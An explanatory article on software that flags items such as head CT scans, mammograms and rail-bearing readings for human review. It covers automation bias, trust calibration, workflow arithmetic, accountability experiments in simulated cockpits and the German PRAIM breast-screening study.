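# Software that flags items for human review in safety-critical work, and who answers for the final decision

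## What flag-for-review software does and what its user decides

Flag-for-review software examines many items, such as medical scans, pipeline readings, prescriptions or X-ray images of bags, and flags the ones that a person should look at. A flag does not specify what to do about the item. The reviewer makes the final determination, meaning the decision that takes effect, such as recalling a patient or shutting down a pipeline. Flagging tools are a type of decision-support software, which gives people information, warnings or advice for decisions they make themselves.

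Many of these tools are used in safety-critical industries, which *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines as those where a failure may kill or seriously injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Its examples include health care, energy, aviation and transport. Bach and colleagues searched for experiments and field studies in which the intended users worked with an actual AI system in such an industry, and only 13 of 481 articles qualified. Much of the vocabulary for the subject therefore comes from older research on cockpits and control rooms.

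### One flag, from scan to record

For example, when a patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, a scanner takes CT images of the head (the input). Software analyses them for bleeding between the skull and the brain and produces a score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software sends a notification (the flag) to the radiologists' worklist. A radiologist opens the scan and judges whether there is a bleed (the review), and the clinicians then decide on a diagnosis and whether to intervene (the final determination). The hospital keeps a record of these steps, which a senior colleague can audit later.

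*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same case to separate two jobs that people often confuse. The radiologist who reviews flags is doing the hospital's ordinary work with the software's help. In the paper's example, overseeing the software is the job of the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's performance. The radiologist reviewing a flagged scan is judging a patient's case and may not know how well the software has performed recently.

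The threshold determines how many bleeds the software misses and how often it raises a false alarm by flagging a scan that has no bleed. Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy that summarises US regulatory filings, lists three thresholds for one product's detection of this kind of bleed on thinly sliced scans. At a threshold of about 0.06, the software detected 91.4% of real bleeds (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 13.3% of scans without one. At about 0.10 the figures were 89.1% and 5.1%, and at about 0.14 they were 86.5% and 3.1%. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest means 49 more missed bleeds in every 1,000 real ones and 102 fewer false alarms in every 1,000 scans without a bleed. Someone chooses the threshold before the scan arrives, and the radiologist on duty has to work with that choice.

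The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits this class of software to flagging scans. Under its rule, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and does not point to any location in the image. The text in the Federal Register (2020) makes the ordinary standard of care the default for every case, flagged or not. According to the FDA's product description, the software passes on nothing from its analysis except the notification. The radiologist therefore knows that a scan was flagged, but not whether its score was barely over the threshold or far above it. This protects the radiologist's judgment from the software's, but it also withholds information that would help in weighing the flag.

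### Flags, recommendations and automatic actions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, describe how much of a job a machine has taken over by dividing the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each can be automated to a different degree. They rate the automation of decisions on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it presents all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ in whether the person is told afterwards. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

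A flag by itself automates much of the analysis but none of the decision. The software has sorted the scans but hasn't proposed any treatment for the patient, so it is at level 1 for the treatment decision. A message advising the doctor to call a neurosurgeon would be a recommendation, at level 4. A pipeline controller that closes a valve unless the operator objects within thirty seconds acts automatically, at level 6.

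The product's label does not show which of these a workplace has. If a hospital requires a call to neurosurgery after every flag, the flag works as a recommendation or something stronger. If staff look only at flagged items, the software makes the final decision on all the others, often without anyone hearing of them, which is close to the top of the scale. The same program can therefore operate at level 1 for one scan and at level 8 or 9 for the next.

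The scale has critics. In a reply to Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and wrote of "a frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions and real life. The levels are probably safer to use for describing what software does than for predicting how well its user will perform.

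### Accountability, liability and trust

The final decision carries two kinds of responsibility. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it, such as a head of department or a public inquiry. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. The two can fall on different parties. For example, a radiologist may have to account to a review panel for a missed bleed while the hospital pays the family. Legislators have also written their own definitions of when a decision counts as human.

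Whether a person's decision is their own depends partly on how they treat the software's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two errors it causes. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the automation gave no alert. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong alert or wrong advice. As they describe it, the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, has the features of an omission error. The driver was watching a film and had ignored prompts to keep his hands on the wheel when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The British Post Office scandal looks more like a commission error by an institution. The Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 sub-postmasters were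 wrongfully prosecuted as a result, despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong.

People also make the opposite error and dismiss software that is right. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) covers both errors and defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour, so a person may trust a tool but have no time to use it. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits of using them. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is in the situation at hand.

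The hard part is matching trust to the tool's capability in the situation at hand. Lee and See want trust to be more than correct on average. It should have good resolution, meaning that a large change in the tool's capability produces a similarly large change in trust, and it should be specific to the function and the moment. For example, at its lowest threshold, the head CT product caught 91.4% of the bleeds on thinly sliced scans, but Innolitics gives 82.4% for thicker slices at the same threshold. A radiologist who trusts the tool equally on both is misjudging it on at least one, even if their overall impression is accurate.

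Experience does not reliably correct such mistakes. The studies that Lee and See review suggest that a system's worst behaviour affects people's trust in it most, and that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one. If a tool starts out unreliable and then improves, some of the distrust remains. Distrust can also persist because people who stop using a tool stop seeing it succeed. Researchers' estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, which makes a universal cut-off doubtful. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

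### The same tool in two workflows

Suppose a person must inspect 100,000 items, and 600 of them are defective. The share of items that are defective, here 0.6%, is called the base rate. A tool flags 90% of the defective items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, which are close to the rates of the head CT software at its middle setting. It correctly flags 540 defective items, but it also flags 4,970 of the 99,400 sound ones. About 10% of the 5,510 flags therefore point to a real defect, and this share is called the positive predictive value.

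The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate as much as on the quality of the tool. Another CT product summarised by Innolitics detected 90.6% of haemorrhages and raised no flag on 93.1% of scans without one. About 12% of its flags would be correct in a hospital where 1% of scans show a haemorrhage, compared with about 70% in a hospital where 15% do.

We now add to the example a person who catches 80% of the defects, or 480, when working alone. We assume for now that the person's errors and the tool's are independent, so the defects the tool misses are no harder for the person to catch than any others.

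In a filter workflow, the person reviews only what the software flags. The tool flags 540 defects and the person recognises 80% of them, so they detect 432 together. That is 48 fewer than the person would detect without the tool, even though the tool is better at detecting defects than the person.

In a second-look workflow, the person judges every item first, and the software then flags some for the person to reopen, as one kind of breast screening software does with mammograms. Suppose the person finds 480 defects and misses 120, and the software flags 108 of those missed. If the person looks again and accepts half of the 108 as defects, the total found rises by 54 to 534.

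| Workflow | Defects found, of 600 | Items the person examines |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 480 | 100,000 |
| Filter | 432 | 5,510 |
| Second look | 534 | 100,000, then about 5,100 again |

The direction of the effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Here *p* is the share of defects that the person catches, *s* is the share that the tool catches, and *a* is the share of correct second-look flags that the person accepts. In a filter workflow, the tool must flag a defect and the person must then catch it, so the workflow finds *s* × *p* of the defects, which cannot exceed *p*. In a second-look workflow, the tool can also flag defects that the person missed, so the workflow finds *p* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *a*, which cannot fall below *p* as long as nobody withdraws a correct first judgment.

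The second look takes labour and patience. If the person marked no sound items on the first pass, the software prompts them to reopen 5,078 items, of which 108 have a defect. That is one in 47, far worse than the one in ten among all flags, because the person has already found most of the real defects. It may be optimistic to assume that the person will accept half of the true requests when there are 46 false ones for each. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention to alerts after many that were false or unimportant, could set in.

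Assuming that the person and the tool err independently also probably understates what the filter workflow finds and overstates what the second look finds, because faint or odd-looking defects are likely to be hard for both. If the tool flags every defect that the person would have found, the filter workflow loses nothing and finds 480, while the second look adds only 30 and finds 510. If instead the person would have caught every defect that the tool misses, the filter finds 420 and the second look 540. The second look finds more in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on how the errors overlap, which can't be worked out from separate accuracy figures for the person and the tool.

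People may also work differently once they have the tool. A reviewer with 5,510 items instead of 100,000 has far more time for each, and the filter workflow would match the unaided person if that extra time raised the reviewer's detection on flagged items from 80% to 89%. A second-look reader who relies on the software to catch mistakes may take less care on the first pass. On the figures above, first-pass detection would have to drop below about 64% before the reader and software together did worse than the unaided person. The comparison with an unaided person doesn't always apply. Nobody can watch every sensor on a railway or a pipeline, so the realistic alternative to a filter there is often no inspection.

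### What the absence of a flag tells the user

In the filter workflow, the person never sees 94,490 items, 60 of which have defects. A missing flag also affects people who look at every item. The chance that an item has a defect is about 1 in 167 before the tool runs, and falls to about 1 in 1,575 if the tool leaves the item unflagged. A user who knows that the software has checked an item and not flagged it therefore has good reason to feel reassured.

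In their instructions, the makers warn users not to infer from the absence of a flag that a scan is clear. According to Innolitics, the indications for the second CT product exclude its use for "ruling out hemorrhage". This is sound advice for any one patient, but it is difficult to follow through a long shift because unflagged scans nearly always have no hemorrhage. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models (2026)*, a study of AI systems that leave out safety-critical findings, concludes that a high-scoring tool makes clinicians complacent, so they don't question its silent omissions and probably won't recover the missing finding alone.

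Lee and See mention a view that sensible operators weigh the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure, and so let a few failures through. If that is right, an omission error does not by itself prove overtrust. A reader with perfectly calibrated trust will spend less effort on unflagged items and will occasionally miss one of the 60. Anyone judging that reader afterwards will see the missed defect but not the thousands of items on which the same habit did no harm.

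### What the user needs in order to be responsible

Flag-for-review arrangements are based on the claim that a tool that only flags items leaves responsibility with its user. This assumes the user could have decided otherwise, which takes time, information, skill and the authority to disagree. Experiments, working deployments, an accident, laws and a study of jurors' judgments each provide evidence on part of the claim.

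Recent papers on oversight give similar lists of what reviewers need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* holds that they need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the right and the practical ability to change what happens. It calls approval without these "largely formal". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)* adds, from earlier work, that reviewers must be in command of themselves, which rules out exhaustion, and must want to do the job properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* says more specifically that where an employer measures throughput, overriding the software must not harm the reviewer's career. A reviewer who may reject any flag, but whose manager counts cases per hour, has formal authority but cannot freely use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that this leaves people responsible for preventing harm without the agency to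 do it.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work (2026)* holds that assessing a system requires judgment at least partly independent of that system. It uses Baum and Laux's distinction between a person whose contribution is necessary for any output and a person who stands outside the process and can only correct it. The second-look workflow provides some of this independence because the user forms a view before seeing the software's output. Designers call the general technique of requiring users to record a judgment first cognitive forcing.

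Reviewers need skill, which using the software can erode. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial process plants, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced, yet must take over when something has already gone wrong and the work is hardest. Citing earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers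 without noticing what they are.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge points out that engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. She calls this "an impossible task". She also concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

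Bainbridge was writing about machines that control a process continuously, and the argument applies only partly to flags. A radiologist in a second-look workflow still reads every scan and stays in practice. A reviewer in a filter workflow sees defects more often than before, in one item in ten instead of one in 167, but never sees the kind of defect that the tool misses and so gets no chance to learn to recognise it. Bainbridge's claim about vigilance also needs qualifying. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures, while people with several other tasks missed many, and experienced pilots did no better. Workload may matter more than human frailty. Newer evidence on skill supports Bainbridge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* gathers studies in which sustained use of AI is associated with weaker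 analytical thinking and vigilance, and in which experts also over-rely on it, especially a little outside their own field.

A railway accident shows how the conditions can fail together. In 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Trackside detectors measure how much hotter a bearing is than the surrounding air. The difference is typically 20 to 25°F for a sound bearing, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024). The three readings along the route were 38°F, 103°F and 253°F, according to investigators quoted in *Trains*. The second reading, at Salem, produced only a non-critical alert to an off-site desk. The third triggered an alert to the crew, when the engineer was already slowing the train for other reasons. *Roll Call* (2024) reported that no federal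 rule governed the detectors and that railways chose their own alarm thresholds.

One analyst staffed the desk, working from home and watching the alerts from every detector on the company's network, with no formal breaks for lunch or the bathroom. PBS reported that the analyst did not see the Salem alert. The alert was based on poor information anyway. Heat from a burning bearing takes a while to reach the outside of the axle (Fortune, 2024), and surveillance footage showed a fire under the car as it passed the detector that read 103°F. Even if the analyst had seen the alert at once, the company's rules called for no action on a single elevated reading. Norfolk Southern has since put two people on the desk, which allows more time for each alert but gives the analysts no more authority to stop a train.

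## Holding people accountable for accuracy in a simulated cockpit

An employer who wants people to check software carefully can tell them that they will have to answer for their decisions. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, tested whether this helps. They gave people in simulated cockpits an automated aid that flagged events and also recommended what to do about them. They planted failures in the aid and counted how many people failed to catch.

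### What students missed with the aid and without it

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone, for a total of 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid, which gave no alert for six of the events and a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

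Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none.

The aid still improved performance overall. Over all 100 events, students averaged 88.7 correct responses with the aid and 83.7 without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the averages were about 83 and 72, a gain of about 11. On the 12 events where it failed, students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses. If students had kept behaving the same way, they would have done better without the aid only if it failed on more than about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which would be a poor assumption in a real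 cockpit, where one error might be shutting down the only working engine.

Excessive trust does not explain the errors well. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated on average that it announced only 81%. They relied heavily on a tool they underrated, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses both an overtrust account of the bias and one that treats it as a mental shortcut. The students' estimates fit the shortcut account better.

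Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map markers made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They were asked about this after the flights, so some may simply have been describing what they had just done.

Skitka also asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. She varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport across 18 versions. The students showed no overall preference for the computer, and most chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka took this as evidence that commission errors come mainly from not checking. However, the scenario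 gave the students both readings, so they did not have to check for themselves.

### Which kinds of accountability reduced errors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then varied what students had to answer for in an experiment, published in 2000 as *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Answering for other parts of the job, such as the tracking task, did not reduce these errors.

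The layout of the task suggests why. Students accountable for tracking have good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid, while those accountable for accuracy need to check a gauge before following an instruction and keep checking when there is no instruction. The gauges were never wrong, so a student who looked could find the right answer.

Accountability can also appear to work when it has only replaced one kind of error with another. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, illustrate this with three intelligence analysts who are equally good at recognising countries that are developing nuclear weapons but have different thresholds for raising the alarm. An analyst who fears blame for a miss will lower that threshold without getting better at the work. In the cockpit, students who had only become quicker to press buttons would have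 missed fewer events but followed more wrong instructions. The accountable students made fewer errors of both kinds, so they were probably using information that the others ignored.

That improvement depends on better information being available. Tetlock and Mellers point out that analysts will make errors under any accountability system when the evidence for two possibilities overlaps. A gauge needle is either in the red zone or not, but a radiologist who looks longer at a faint shadow on a head scan may still be unable to tell whether it is a bleed or nothing.

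The result with professionals was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who were used to highly computerised cockpits, using simulated flights that allowed both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

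There are at least two possible explanations for this. Pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case the feeling does not cause the checking. The researchers found the association only when they went back over the data, and it cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, the study gives an employer little reason to expect that telling experienced staff they are responsible will change what they do.

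### Why "you are responsible" can fail as an instruction

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments to find when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them, or makes them worse. They concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants accuracy and a sound process rather than a particular result.

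These conditions exist because people have easier ways to satisfy an audience than thinking hard. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested three responses to accountability in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989). Their model predicts that people who know the audience's view, and have not yet committed themselves, will move towards it. People who do not know the audience's view cannot do this, so they try to anticipate objections from several directions. People who have taken a position put their effort into defending it.

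Suppose a hospital buys software to flag head scans, and the head of radiology praises it at the launch and tells the staff that they remain responsible for every diagnosis. The radiologists know that their boss likes the software, so agreeing with it is the easiest decision to defend. If they are asked for their reasons only at an inquiry after a missed bleed, they have already committed to a diagnosis and will be inclined to justify it. Telling them that they are responsible can therefore lead them to defer to the software when they decide and then to defend the diagnosis when it is questioned. A researcher interviewed by Government Executive (2017) summarized the general finding: "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

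Wording matters too. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) describe how changing a word or two can turn a curious question into an accusation, as when people are asked to "justify" or "defend" their views instead of to "help us to understand" them. They think that some of the benefits found in laboratories may come from the respect implied by interviewing people about their reasoning. A review meeting that feels like a prosecution may not have those benefits, even if reviewers ask about the same decisions.

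### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Process accountability means answering for how one reached a decision, and outcome accountability means answering for how it turned out. A reviewer under process accountability might have to show that they opened every flagged scan and compared it with an earlier one. Under outcome accountability, the department would count how many bleeds the reviewer missed.

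Most of the laboratory evidence that Patil and colleagues review favours process accountability. In those experiments, it made people's probability estimates better calibrated, led them to search more thoroughly for information and made them less likely to persist with a failing choice. Stress may be part of the explanation, since people who answer only for results can be blamed for bad luck. In one of the exceptions, outcome accountability reduced performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to judge a pattern as a whole, which is arguably closer to reading a scan.

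Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory advantage carries over to workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators would count as a good procedure, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually know exactly which procedure their organisation approves of, and they can satisfy the organisation by following it. A reviewer can therefore comply by ticking "checked" beside each flag without looking at it.

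Outcome accountability performed better in a much longer experiment. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different forms of accountability, or to none, in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Forecasters with some form of accountability beat those with none. Those who answered for their accuracy beat those who answered for following good forecasting practice, and the gap grew over time. However, forecasters under process accountability, who had to explain their thinking, shared knowledge that made other people more accurate. Combining the two produced better forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

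The forecasters could learn from their mistakes because every question eventually had a known answer. A reviewer who wrongly clears an item may never learn of the mistake, so outcome accountability would work the same way only if someone followed up on cleared items.

Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy would also require the right measure. Tetlock and Mellers note that a forecaster can nearly always be right about summer rain in Phoenix by predicting none. Likewise, a reviewer who passes every item when only 0.6% are defective is right 99.4% of the time but finds no defects. A manager should therefore count missed defects and false alarms separately, and tell reviewers how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed defect.

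### How far the cockpit results carry

The student experiments are strong evidence that an aid can cause people to miss things, because Skitka compared the same six events with and without it. They are weaker evidence about how large the effect is at work, because the students had minutes of practice, were fulfilling a course requirement and had nothing to lose. They also had a second source of information that was always right, which few reviewers have.

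Accountability can help professionals in some settings. One experiment listed by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, gave professional regulators and students a judgment task with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall of the information and protected them from recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information. It also affected how long they took to decide.

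The extra time that accountability can require is a practical difficulty. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, in which the most common effect was longer decision times. If accountability works by making people spend longer on each case, it will do little to improve the accuracy of a reviewer whose manager counts cases per hour.

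The age of the automation is another reason for caution. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that most accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, and that it is unclear whether the findings apply to current technology. The cockpit aid gave short instructions that a student could compare with a gauge a few centimetres away. A current AI system may give a fluent explanation with its advice, and checking that explanation can take longer than doing the original task. Accountability for accuracy might make people read the explanation more carefully without giving them any independent evidence. It might also make them more deferential, since they could repeat the software's reasons when asked for their own.

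### Whether training or a second person helps

Skitka's team tried other remedies with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The task was a shorter version of the earlier one, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. In each pair, both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

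On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either, which is surprising if the second person is thought of as an independent check. If each person independently misses about 31% of the unannounced events, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs would then have missed about 0.6 events instead of 1.85, and a difference that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews of each kind.

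Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, as one reason a second person might not help. She cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The co-pilots' arithmetic may also have kept them from watching the gauges. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted in professional two-person crews too, but according to Skitka it had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone, so it could not measure what the second pilot contributed.

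Instructions to check the aid did no better. Some students learned that they *must* verify every instruction, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each one, but neither measure significantly reduced errors. Training did help when it described omission and commission errors and explained how to avoid them. Crews with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with ordinary training. The training did not reduce omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their published account.

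The difference probably arises because a wrong instruction prompts people to remember their training and check. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing prompts them to check, so they have to watch constantly. This kind of training may therefore help reviewers reject false alarms, but it offers less protection against problems the software never flags.

In the crew experiment, both students watched the same screen, heard from the same aid and gave one response between them, so each could assume that the other was checking. The experiment therefore does not show that second reviewers are useless. Two reviewers who examine an item separately, and record their answers before comparing them, cannot rely on each other to check. The EU's requirement that two people separately confirm certain biometric matches is closer to this arrangement than to Skitka's crews. But if both reviewers see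 the software's output first, it can mislead them in the same direction.

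## Breast screening software that asks radiologists to look again

In Skitka's experiments, students followed wrong instructions even with the word "Verify" beside them. Designers can go further by having the software show its opinion only after users have recorded their own. The largest test of this idea is in breast screening. Many programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and track which women turn out to have cancer.

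### The older computer marks

The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marked possible cancers, and the radiologist decided whether any needed more tests. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram before consulting the marks. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, describe clinical studies in which each radiologist followed this order strictly, recording one interpretation without the marks and then immediately another with them. The software spread quickly after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

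The results in ordinary practice were disappointing. At seven US facilities that adopted the marks between 1998 and 2002, the share of healthy women whom radiologists recalled rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies rose by a fifth. Cancer detection rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Lehman and colleagues later compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with the marks and 130,000 read without them, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 in both groups. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result.

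The number of marks probably explains part of it. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues discuss, the marks would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

The cancers that the software left unmarked may be another part. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the marks, sensitivity was 83.3% with them and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, but they also cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. Such misses are omission errors, and telling radiologists to read the images before seeing the marks may not prevent them if the radiologists take less care over the first look.

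A randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, was more favourable, concluding that one radiologist using the software's marks could be an alternative to two radiologists. The trial tested whether the marks could replace a second radiologist, while the US studies measured whether they improved a single radiologist's work.

### What German radiologists see

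In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 12 screening sites that added AI software made by the Berlin company Vara.

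One of the software's models picks out examinations that look clearly normal. Another, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out those that look highly suspicious. The thresholds put about 60% of examinations in the normal group and 1.5% in the suspicious group, and the software makes no prediction about the rest.

Radiologists see a "normal" tag in the worklist before they open an examination from the normal group. Examinations without a prediction have no tag, and radiologists read them as usual. If the software rates an examination highly suspicious, it shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged the examination clear. The radiologist must then accept or reject the suggestion. Eisemann and colleagues call this feature the safety net. In the example shown in Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study*, a white square surrounds the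 suspicious region.

The safety net asks radiologists to look again after they have made their own reading, a design known as cognitive forcing. If a radiologist accepts the alert, that reading changes to "suspicious", but the woman is recalled only if the conference agrees. With the "normal" tag, the radiologist knows the software's opinion before looking at the images.

### What the safety net found

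Between July 2021 and February 2023, the 12 sites screened 463,094 women, and 119 radiologists read the images. For each examination, a radiologist could choose the AI viewer or the usual one. Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. The AI group therefore included 260,739 women, and for 152,970 of them only one reader had used the AI viewer.

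After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows the results of the safety net in the AI group.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rates the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
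| Radiologist judges it clear and sees the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepts the alert | 1,077 |
| Conference recalls the woman | 541 |
| Doctors confirm cancer | 204 |

An alert appeared for about one woman in 117, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The older systems produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer found. The safety net does better partly because it shows no alert when the radiologist has already seen the problem.

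Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts, and the conferences declined to recall half of the women whose alerts a radiologist had accepted. Radiologists also spent longer on safety-net examinations, with a median reading time of 99 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a prediction, although suspicious images probably take longer to read in any case.

The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 between the groups. The two figures come from different calculations, so their agreement makes it more likely that the safety net caused most of the gain. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that is true only where the other radiologist had also judged the examination clear, because one suspicious reading is enough to call a conference.

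The 1,156 rejected alerts are harder to judge. Some rejections spared healthy women a recall, and others may have dismissed a real cancer, which could also affect the radiologist's liability. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to show how many rejections were mistakes.

### What the "normal" tag did

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the "normal" tag. The mean was 39 seconds, compared with 67 for all other examinations, a reduction of 43%. The tag doesn't account for all of this difference, because clearly normal images are quicker to read with or without it. The researchers could measure reading times only in the AI viewer, so they had no times for similar images read outside it.

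Radiologists disagreed with the tag on 8,032 examinations and sent them to a conference, which recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" in a useful way by discouraging unnecessary recalls, but the same bias could also discourage necessary ones.

The raw counts are ambiguous about whether the "normal" tag made radiologists less watchful. Among examinations that the software classed as normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the comparison group, where neither reader used the AI viewer. This is what one would expect if the tag did have that effect. But the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, different radiologists contributed different numbers of examinations to each group, and some may have switched to their usual viewer when a tagged examination looked doubtful.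 The AI group also had slightly more recalls among these women (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which does not suggest that radiologists were passing their examinations without a careful look.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened under a filter workflow, in which nobody reads the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

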